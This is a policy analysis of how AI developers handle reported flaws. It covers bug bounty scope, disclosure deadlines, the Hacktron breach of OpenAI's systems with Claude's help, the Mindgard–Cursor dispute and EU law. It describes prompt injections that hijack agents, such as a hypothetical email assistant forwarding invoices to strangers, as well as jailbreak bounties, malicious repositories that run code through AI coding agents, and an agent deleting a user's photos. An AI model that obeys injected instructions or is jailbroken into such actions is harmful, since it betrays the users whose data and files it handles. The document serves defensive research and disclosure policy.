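| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
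| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (content the model has made up) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and only 11 policies took any position on jailbreaks, but vendors accepted problems much more readily when the policy named the damage, such as access to someone's data, than when it named the technique or the kind of bad answer. A reporter's choice of words could therefore matter. The email assistant that forwards invoices to strangers could be described as a prompt injection, which four policies exclude, or as a failure to protect data, which no policy excludes. Vendors also readily accepted reports of model extraction, and Piao and colleagues suggest this is because the vendor's own intellectual property is at risk.

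Eight vendors excluded problems because they had no demonstrable impact, which was the most common reason. Seven described the behaviour as expected, five said they could not reproduce such problems reliably, and four considered the risk low. Only two gave OpenAI's reason, that they could not patch the problem. A researcher can answer a complaint about impact with better evidence, but will find it much harder to dispute that a behaviour is expected, because the vendor decides what counts as expected. Skyscanner, for example, listed some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models", though it also gave researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias, which most vendors did not.

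Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The comparison is rough because the incidents come from a database that relies on news coverage and public submissions, so it probably contains too much misinformation and too few security failures that companies quietly fixed. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through a dedicated reporting channel and let outside researchers study the data, but they do not conclude that bounties should cover these problems.

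In support of this view, developers seem to revise the scope of their policies as their products change, without anyone forcing them. The first AI-related entry in any of these policies, in December 2018, was Tripadvisor's refusal to accept attacks on its AI systems. Of the 205 later changes up to 2025, 38% concerned what vendors accept and 19% what they exclude. But a published policy does not show what happens to a report after it arrives, and the study could not cover private bounties or internal testing.

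### The rules at four large developers

OpenAI has extended its rules since that study. On 25 March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. The programme does not pay for "general product improvements", according to the rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*.

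OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks, but by invitation. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. Applications closed on 15 September 2025, so anyone who found such a jailbreak a month later would have had to wait for another campaign or report it without payment.

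OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional security findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). But when its safety programme launched, the limit for flaws in its agents was $7,500 (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*).

| OpenAI's route | What it is for | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Security bounty | Security vulnerabilities, such as unauthorised access | $172,000 with bonuses |
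| Safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other specified abuse | $7,500 for agents |
| Private biology campaign, 2025 | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| Separate safety channels | Other jailbreaks, hallucinations and content problems | None as of 2025 |

The maximum rewards give a skilled researcher a strong financial reason to work on OpenAI's servers before its models. They are not directly comparable, though, because a stolen database and a misbehaving agent can do very different amounts of damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026.

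OpenAI also controls when a finder may publish. In 2023, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* required finders to keep details secret until the company authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of a report. Under the 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025), the company aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks for secrecy while it works on a fix. Once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, it agrees on a publication date with the finder, but the policy sets no deadline. The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks or hallucinations, so OpenAI doesn't assign them CVE numbers. It generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers either, so it could repair a serious fault in ChatGPT without adding an entry to the public CVE list.

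OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it is the one that finds a flaw. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it, in certain circumstances, to tell coordinators, government agencies or the public about another company's flaw without that company's consent. This difference would be hard to defend on principle. If a vendor's refusal to consent should not always keep a flaw secret, the same should apply when the vendor is OpenAI.

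Google asks for less secrecy. It pays only researchers who give it time to fix the flaw, but it sums up its position as "we buy bugs, not silence" and says it does not try to control what they disclose. In October 2025 it opened a dedicated AI bounty paying up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as outside the program's scope, though Google still encourages people to report them. Google (2023) had likewise excluded copyright complaints from its bounty because its AI products already had a dedicated channel for them.

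Microsoft has explained how it grades flaws. In mid-2025, according to Piao and colleagues, it had a separate severity table for common vulnerabilities in AI systems, which described the attacks it had in mind. It had also changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mainly to adjust reward criteria and amounts. Microsoft can still grade a report too low, but the researcher can use the published table to dispute the grade.

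Anthropic has gone furthest towards treating jailbreaks as reportable flaws. Piao and colleagues found that it sought reports on the safety of its Claude models and had expanded its bounty, reasoning that safeguards improve with attention. Its open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 weakens the argument that jailbreaks cannot fit into a disclosure programme. Anthropic limits the task by concentrating on particular dangers, much as OpenAI does in its private biology campaigns.

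### The Hacktron report

In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI's internal systems with help from Anthropic's Claude. They combined a flaw in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, with a weakness in OpenAI's own login system. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached an internal code repository in under 72 hours. They proved their access by submitting a harmless change, then stopped. The Wall Street Journal's report, which Rai relays in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, mentions only one employee's account and adds that the researchers were taking part in OpenAI's bounty program.

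OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after the report by narrowing what a forum login could access and cancelling the affected sessions. Discourse released a fix after two days, according to Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori hanno usato Claude per colpire OpenAI*. On 1 September OpenAI paid the team $6,500, which it said rewarded "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse".

The sum looks small for access to a private code repository, and OpenAI's explanation shows why scope matters. The two flaws together had an effect that neither had alone, but OpenAI valued only the part in its own login system, so it could pay for a moderate bug where an outsider might see a break-in. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since a company that pays people to attack a supplier's software may encourage attacks the supplier never agreed to. Its rules have also long let it make the final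 decision. In 2023, Security Affairs quoted a provision allowing OpenAI to change a report's priority and reward at its "sole discretion", with a detailed explanation to the researcher if it lowered the priority.

There is little sign that the disagreement over value delayed the repair. In the blog post that CNA quotes in *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*, Hacktron thanked OpenAI for its "attention to detail and fast resolution". Hacktron now has a commercial reason to be polite, because OpenAI has become a partner, according to its press page, *メディア*. But the 14-hour fix is strong evidence that OpenAI can act quickly on a flaw it recognises as its own.

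The case provides almost no evidence of how OpenAI treats flaws in its models. The researchers used Claude to break a forum and a login system of the kind a bank or newspaper might run. Everyone agreed that strangers should not be able to read OpenAI's code, but there would be no such agreement at the outset about a report that GPT-5 gives dangerous advice or treats one group of people worse than another.

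### When exclusion leaves a finding with no owner

On 29 May 2025 a researcher writing as requilence (2025) told OpenAI that ChatGPT seemed to have revealed someone else's data. The researcher received an automated acknowledgement, and a follow-up on 10 June got no reply from a person. The researcher published a warning on 15 July. OpenAI then explained that the model had received an empty input and made the data up, and the researcher apologised. Developers could cite this as the kind of mistaken report that wastes their time. However, OpenAI gave its explanation only after 47 days and a public post, and an earlier explanation would have prevented the false alarm.

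The other report, described in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026), apparently identified a real flaw: ChatGPT had exposed information belonging to other users. By Uzonyi's account, OpenAI's bug bounty program reopened the report, accepted it at the highest priority and paid $2,000. Bugcrowd lists it as fixed. OpenAI said its analysis was still under way and had not approved publication of the details, so outsiders have only the researcher's version.

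In both reports, it was unclear whether the model had leaked real data or invented it. Six of the seven policies that mention hallucination exclude it, while none excludes access to data. A reviewer who sees only a suspicious answer can't tell which rule applies until someone with access to the company's records investigates. In such cases the developer still has to triage the report despite the exclusion, and a reviewer who applies the exclusion too early may dismiss a real leak.

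OpenAI's threshold for prompt injections has a similar weakness. In the invented Larkmail case, the assistant forwarded the invoice in seven of twenty tests, or 35%, which is too low to qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty. But a stranger who sent three such emails would succeed at least once about 73% of the time, if each attempt were independent. OpenAI may need some threshold to spare its reviewers too much retesting, but it would make more sense to set a lower one where an attacker can easily try again.

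The agent that deletes someone's only holiday photographs falls into a different gap. OpenAI's announcement covers harmful actions by agents where the harm is plausible and material, which seems to include this case. But ITPro reports that an attacker must also be able to abuse the problem, and here there was no attacker. A report of the deletion might go to the safety team, to customer support or to nobody.

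Leaving a problem out of a bounty is a sound decision if the developer passes the report to a team that can change the system and tells the reporter what that team decided. A complaint about toxic answers may well belong with the people who train the model, who could make better use of many such complaints than a security engineer could make of one. The teams behind OpenAI's two public bounties may pass reports to each other in a similar way, but it is less clear what happens to reports that fit neither bounty. Piao and colleagues suggest that data scientists may receive the AI reports while software engineers receive the ordinary ones, but they offer this only as a provocative simplification and ask other researchers to find out which departments actually receive them. Developers could settle the matter by publishing how many reports their safety channels receive and how many lead to a change,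 as Google did for its AI bounty.

A developer that doesn't count a flaw as a vulnerability also has a weaker claim to the finder's silence. OpenAI asks for secrecy while it works on a fix, which is reasonable if it is working on one. If it has decided that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability, or that the jailbreak can't be fixed, the finder has to keep the secret indefinitely and gets nothing in return. If the flaw only makes a chatbot swear, the developer should let the finder publish. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions is a harder case, because publication could help people who want to build weapons, while silence leaves the decision with a company that has already declined to act.

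## The view that publication gets flaws fixed, and the evidence for it

Some researchers argue that a developer fixes a flaw promptly once its customers know about it, so a finder whose private report doesn't lead to a fix should tell the public. This is the old argument for full disclosure, although most people who apply it to AI today report privately first and publish only if that fails.

### Why a vendor might delay

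When an attacker exploits a flaw, most of the harm falls on the vendor's customers. The vendor suffers only if those customers sue, demand refunds or leave. A repair costs the vendor money immediately, because engineers have to stop other work. A vendor that looks only at its own costs therefore has a reason to wait until customers find out, and publication makes waiting more expensive by informing them.

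Publication also informs attackers, so users don't automatically gain from it. Suppose a flaw would stay open for 30 weeks if kept secret and cause one unit of harm a week. If publication gets it fixed in four weeks, but attackers cause five units a week in the meantime, the total falls from 30 units to 20. If the fix takes ten weeks, the total rises to 50. The argument therefore holds only if vendors respond to publication quickly enough to outweigh the help it gives attackers. The total is lower if users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw.

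### Mindgard and Cursor

Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, found a flaw in Cursor's AI code editor. On Windows, a malicious project could run an attacker's program as soon as a developer opened the project. The flaw was in Cursor's ordinary code and did not involve an AI model. *Cursor 0day* (Portnoy, 2026) gives Mindgard's account of what happened next. The table adds Cursor's statements and the CVE record.

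| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's published security address |
| 18 December | Mindgard asks whether Cursor has received the report |
| 13 January 2026 | Mindgard asks on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor |
| 15 January | Cursor's security chief replies that an automated invitation to its private bounty failed, and Mindgard resubmits the report through HackerOne, the bounty platform |
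| 16 January | Mindgard learns that the report is closed as out of scope and objects; HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report |
| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details |
| 16 February to 1 April | Mindgard asks repeatedly for an update and hears nothing from Cursor |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes full details |
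| 15 July | Cursor answers on its public forum |
| 17 July | VulnCheck, another security company, publishes a CVE record for the flaw |
| August | Cursor announces a fix and tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later |

Mindgard waited 211 days, more than four times CERT/CC's limit and more than twice Project Zero's.

In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor argued that the flaw was outside its bug bounty because customers share responsibility for security. Customers choose which projects to open, and Cursor offers a restricted mode, Workspace Trust, for projects they don't trust. Cursor also pointed out that the flaw affected only Windows, and only if the malicious file was already in the project. It admitted it had been too slow to tell Mindgard its decision.

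Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* replied that customers can share responsibility only for choices they can see, and that Cursor gave them no warning that opening a folder would run a program. Workspace Trust was off by default, and turning it on disabled the AI features people used Cursor for. Mindgard's argument is stronger, because developers often open a stranger's code to find out whether it is safe. Makers of similar tools had also treated the same kind of flaw as their own to fix, in one case as early as 2020. Cursor's point about scope is at most a reason not to pay for the report.

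It is harder to tell whether publication caused the repair, because accounts conflict about when Cursor fixed the flaw. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Cursor fixed it shortly before Mindgard published. According to a customer's post on Cursor's forum, the press quoted a spokesperson as saying the company addressed it on 13 July, the day before publication. But It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quotes a spokesperson who said, after publication, "we are addressing this", and Cursor's forum statement of 15 July didn't mention a fix.

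Mindgard's evidence doesn't settle the date either. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) established that Mindgard had last tested the flaw on 30 April, in a version that Cursor had since replaced several times. Mindgard should have tested the current version before saying publicly that the flaw was unfixed. Still, even the earliest possible date for the fix is six weeks after Mindgard told HackerOne that it would publish. If HackerOne passed the warning on, the threat of publication may have led Cursor to fix the flaw before Mindgard published.

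The evidence is clearer that publication made Cursor tell its customers about the repair. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer explained that their security team had paused use of Cursor after Mindgard's post and would not accept press reports as proof of a fix. Their own tests suggested that the flaw was gone, but they could find no confirmation from Cursor. Cursor then updated its statement, and its staff replied to the request, confirming that they had changed the underlying behaviour. The customer's pause and demand for confirmation are close to how publication is supposed to work, but this is only one customer.

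Mindgard also stood to gain from publishing, since an unfixed flaw in a famous editor is good advertising and its post ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. That doesn't make its dates wrong, and Cursor has admitted that it replied slowly.

Cursor did act on some other private reports. The Hacker News found that on 13 February, while Mindgard was waiting, Cursor published an advisory, with a fix, for a different flaw that the security company Novee had reported. In August, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) described another flaw that Cursor fixed in three days before closing the report as merely "informative". Cursor could evidently fix flaws quickly without a public campaign. In Mindgard's case, a failed automation and a decision about scope seem to explain the delay at least as well as a deliberate choice to let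 customers bear the risk.

### How other makers of AI coding tools responded

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, put the same pressure on many companies at once. In August 2025 he published roughly one report a day on flaws in AI products, mostly coding agents that can run commands on a developer's computer. Willison (2025) noted in *The Summer of Johann* that by mid-August the series had covered ten products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Devin and Cursor. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a later conference paper on the project, counts more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities.

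Rehberger told every vendor about the flaws before he published them. His announcement of the series, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), reports that many vendors fixed their flaws quickly, some within days. Others fixed theirs late or not at all, and the project's website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), lists exposing unresponsive vendors as one of its aims.

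In June 2026 the security company Cymulate published a similar comparison. It had told several makers of AI coding tools about flaws of the kind Mindgard found, and The Hacker News summarised their replies. The table shows these replies alongside two of Rehberger's findings for which Dunateo (2025), in *CyberNews*, lists CVE numbers.

| Product | Finder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Rehberger, 2025 | CVE-2025-53773 |
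| Claude Code | Rehberger, 2025 | CVE-2025-55284 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Cymulate, 2026 | GitHub paid a bounty, then lowered the severity; no fix by 4 June |
| Gemini CLI | Cymulate, 2026 | Google agreed that the flaw was valid; no fix by 4 June |
| Codex desktop app | Cymulate, 2026 | OpenAI closed the report as not applicable |
| Cursor CLI | Cymulate, 2026 | Cursor closed the report as informative after eight days |
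| Kiro | Cymulate, 2026 | AWS fixed a different flaw, credited Cymulate and assigned a CVE number |

Google's reply best supports this argument because Google agreed that the flaw was real and still hadn't fixed it. OpenAI and Cursor rejected the reports they received, so more time alone would not have produced a repair. Publication can lead a vendor to prioritize a flaw it has accepted, and it can let outsiders judge whether a rejection was reasonable. For example, OpenAI reasoned that an attacker able to plant the file must already have access to the system, but The Hacker News pointed out that Cymulate had reported a different situation.

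Publicly naming a company may get the reported flaw fixed without improving how the company handles later reports. Cursor appeared in Rehberger's series, but four months later it lost Mindgard's first report. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported eight more flaws in seven coding agents, four of which had no patch when the details came out.

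### Measuring the effect of publication

Individual cases can't show how fast a vendor would have acted if nobody had published. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tried to measure this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a public vulnerability database, and estimated the chance that a vendor would patch a still-unpatched flaw at any given moment. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that kept their code private.

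For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, it would take 69 days for the vendor to be more likely than not to have patched. If publication raised that chance to 2.5%, it would take 28 days. Assuming the chance stays the same from day to day, the average wait would fall by 60%, so users would suffer less harm overall as long as publication multiplied the weekly harm by less than two and a half. The increase could easily be larger than that for a flaw that attackers had not known about and could exploit at once, but it would be well below that for a flaw they were already using.

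The estimate comes from software of the early 2000s, and the published flaws were not a random sample. People may have been quicker to publish flaws that vendors could patch easily, which would make disclosure look more effective than it was. But the effect is large, and only a strong bias could explain all of it.

More recent figures are consistent with an effect but also show its limits. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the results of several programmes that report software flaws. Vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93%) that Project Zero reported with a 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Only 26% of the bugs from syzbot, an automated system that posts most of the Linux kernel bugs it finds on public mailing lists, were fixed within 90 days. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in their targets and in the quality and severity of their reports,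 so the gap can't be attributed to any single cause.

Even so, the syzbot figure counts against the view that publicity is enough. The economic argument assumes that a vendor could fix the flaw but prefers not to. Volunteers who maintain free software may have more reports than they can handle, and publishing the reports doesn't give them more time. Large AI developers are more like that vendor, since they have money and engineers and choose how to use them.

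### The face-analysis audits

All of this evidence concerns faults in code. For trained models, the best-known test of whether publication gets flaws fixed is *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products were much less accurate for women with darker skin than for men with lighter skin.

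Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, about seven months after the first results, and also tested Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
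| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies the auditors had named improved by 18 to 30 percentage points, and all three ended up ahead of Amazon and Kairos, which the auditors had not named. This is good evidence that public naming can change a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results to show whether they were improving too. The auditors had also sent the companies their results before publication, so private notice may have contributed.

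The second test used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have improved on those without improving as much elsewhere. Raji and others warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that a narrow audit may produce equally narrow improvements. Dooley and colleagues then tested a different task in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), measuring how well products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google detected faces in photographs of reduced quality. The products made more mistakes with people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine. The first audit had found the opposite gender gap.

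IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classification feature. The audits of these products are still relevant to AI flaws that cause harm without an attacker. Nobody could use the published error rates to break into anything, so publishing them did the public almost no harm. Discrimination and misinformation, which few vendors accept in their bounties, are often flaws of this kind, and the case for prompt publication is strongest for them.

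### The case for secrecy

Publishing a flaw that attackers can use can harm people, sometimes immediately. In late April 2026, a team published a flaw in Linux, the operating system behind most web servers, that it had found with an hour of AI scanning. Within days, Iranian attackers were using it to take over servers, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Publication can do harm even after a fix exists, because many users install updates late.

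A finder can reduce the risk of helping attackers by announcing that a flaw exists without explaining how it works, as Project Zero does. Customers can still pressure the vendor. This works less well when a flaw is simple. The Hacker News could explain the Cursor flaw in about a sentence, so almost any useful warning to developers would have informed attackers too.

The case for secrecy is strongest when no update can undo the disclosure. If someone publishes a way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a chatbot, the developer can at least block it on its own servers. It can't do this for an *open-weight* model, whose files anyone can download and run, because it doesn't control the copies. The method would keep working as long as people kept the files. Any instructions published as proof would remain dangerous even if every copy of the model disappeared. Publication would then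 do permanent harm and could not lead to the fix that usually justifies it.

That is a good reason never to publish the method or the instructions, but it hardly justifies saying nothing at all. Governments, and companies deciding whether to build on the model, need to know that its safeguards fail, and the developer may handle its next model differently if they know. An independent expert could confirm the finding privately so that the public need not rely on the finder's word. Some risk would remain, because attackers who learn that a safeguard has failed would know where to look.

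### Transluce's policy

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, tries to use publication as pressure while taking these dangers into account. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, divides its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws, and treats the two differently.

Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. This category includes ordinary computer security flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that involve serious cyber or biological dangers. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, or later if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may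 also tell other companies whose systems may share the flaw.

Transluce mostly studies behavioural flaws, including flattery of users, deception, manipulation and harmful answers about mental health. These flaws have no standard notice period. Transluce asks whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it before publication, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user's delusions, attackers gain little from learning about it, but parents might choose a different product. Transluce could reasonably publish that finding at once.

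Developers may object that this gives Transluce the same kind of discretion that researchers criticize developers for having. One company could learn from a newspaper that its model flatters users, while a competitor with a similar flaw gets two months' notice. Transluce has published its criteria, which many developers have not done, but a developer that disagrees has nobody to appeal to.

A universal jailbreak with no feasible fix fails the definition's third condition, even though Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability. Read literally, the policy puts the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix in the category without a standard notice period. Transluce's exceptions probably prevent the worst outcome. It may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and it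 says this is especially likely with open-weight models. It may also give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

Under another exception, Transluce may publish a flaw without notifying the developer if the developer lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers better and offer them legal protection, but publishing a serious flaw without warning would also harm the developers' users. Transluce also accepts that confidentiality agreements may sometimes prevent it from following its own policy.

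Transluce may withhold some of the inputs that trigger a flaw, to check later whether the developer fixed the general problem or only blocked the published examples. This is a sensible way to avoid the weakness of the face-analysis audit, which used the same photographs twice.

### Whether 90 days is still the right limit

Transluce's 60-day window is shorter than Project Zero's current 90 days, and some researchers think even 60 is too long. In May 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argued that the reasoning behind the 90-day window no longer holds because of AI. According to The Decoder's summary of his argument, the window was based on the assumptions that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only one who has, that anyone else will take a while to find it, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack.

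Anand had a counterexample for each. He was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a serious flaw in an online shop. With a language model's help, he built a working attack in 30 minutes from a published patch for React, a popular tool for building websites. When another researcher agreed to a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw so that distributors could prepare patches, third parties who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

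Lbath and colleagues looked for the same change in public records up to the end of October 2026 and mostly did not find it. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. Among flaws that attackers used soon after publication, the median time from the CVE record to a listing in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities stayed between two and five days from 2022 to 2026. Yet the number of CVE records from January to October more than doubled, from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

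Anand's examples show what attackers and researchers can now do, while the records show what usually happens, so both can be right. A median reveals little about the few flaws that matter most, and attackers were already fast before AI tools improved, so they had little time left to save. The exploitation figures also cover only flaws published by mid-July. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have absorbed many more findings without slowing down, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale. The records aren't yet enough to tell these explanations apart.

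Their evidence on duplicate discovery supports Anand's view. An older estimate was that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secret flaws each year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

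Duplicate discovery favours a shorter limit, but current repair times make one risky. If vendors kept to the pace in the Zero Day Initiative's records, well over half of those flaws would become public before they were fixed under the 30-day limit that Project Zero plans for 2028. Even Chrome's developers, who are unusually quick, took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2026. Shorter limits will protect users only if vendors speed up in response. They may do so, because the Zero Day Initiative's median repair time is just below its own 120-day limit, as it would be if vendors worked to the deadline. Chrome's developers also fixed flaws in 16 to 26 days when the reports credited an AI system, which shows that at least one well-funded vendor can make repairs much faster.

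Neither Anand nor Lbath and colleagues measured how long developers take to correct a model's behaviour. A vendor that misses a 30-day limit on an ordinary bug can usually finish the patch a few weeks later, but a developer that misses it on a jailbreak may have no patch coming. The person who found the jailbreak then has to decide whether publishing the details would press the developer to act or only put users at risk.

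## The view that law should impose the duty to report and repair

Supporters of legal duties want a public authority to be able to order a developer to act on a reported flaw, and to fine it if it doesn't. A finder wouldn't then have to publish the flaw, and risk helping attackers, to get it repaired. A law would also reach companies that the press ignores.

### What companies have promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. Sixteen companies made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and also agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

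These agreements set no deadline for repairing a reported flaw, and no regulator can fine a company just for breaking one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but it is hard to show that a company broke a vague promise. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments 17 months before it failed to follow up on Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report. It could still claim to have kept them because it had an address for reports.

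Companies' voluntary promises may have done some good. For instance, Google announced rewards for reporting AI bugs three months after the White House commitments. But many of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel, and a law could also bind these vendors, most of which had never signed any commitment.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which means most hardware and software sold in the EU. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes the Act as a move from voluntary sharing of information about vulnerabilities to legal obligations. The Act applies to AI products because they are software, and it also covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work. Larkmail's phone app and the servers behind it would therefore probably be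 covered, but a chatbot that people use only through a website might not be.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They apply when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers submit the notification through a single online platform, which sends it to the computer security incident response team in the manufacturer's main EU country and, except in very unusual circumstances, to ENISA,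 the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Ordinary red-team findings don't trigger the reporting duty. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, includes a recital (an explanatory note that guides interpretation) that exempts vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing from mandatory notification. TechTarget says the duty also excludes routine bugs and vulnerabilities that the manufacturer patches before anyone exploits them.

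If the Larkmail events happened a year later, in 2027, the researcher's report of 2 March would not require Larkmail to notify anyone. But if Larkmail discovered at noon on 13 March that a stranger had collected customers' invoices in the same way, its early warning would be due by noon on 14 March and its full notification by noon on 16 March. If switching off automatic forwarding on 17 March counted as a corrective or mitigating measure, the final report would be due by 31 March, more than three weeks before the lasting repair.

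Larkmail would also have to inform the affected users. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the response team may tell users itself if the manufacturer doesn't do so in time. After a severe incident, it may also inform the public or require the manufacturer to do so. This lets a public body that doesn't sell security products apply some of the pressure of publication and decide how much to reveal.

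Anyone may also voluntarily notify a response team or ENISA of any vulnerability in a product, even one that nobody has exploited, and the recipient must protect the information. This could help a researcher whose emails to the manufacturer go unanswered. But response teams may handle mandatory notifications first, and the provision on outside reports requires them to alert the manufacturer promptly only if the report concerns active exploitation or a severe incident.

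### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for powerful general-purpose models and for AI systems in sensitive uses. Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". So the article requires red-teaming, but it requires providers to notify the AI Office only of serious incidents, not of every flaw that red-teamers find.

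Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, or by satisfying the Commission in some other way. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for disruption to critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

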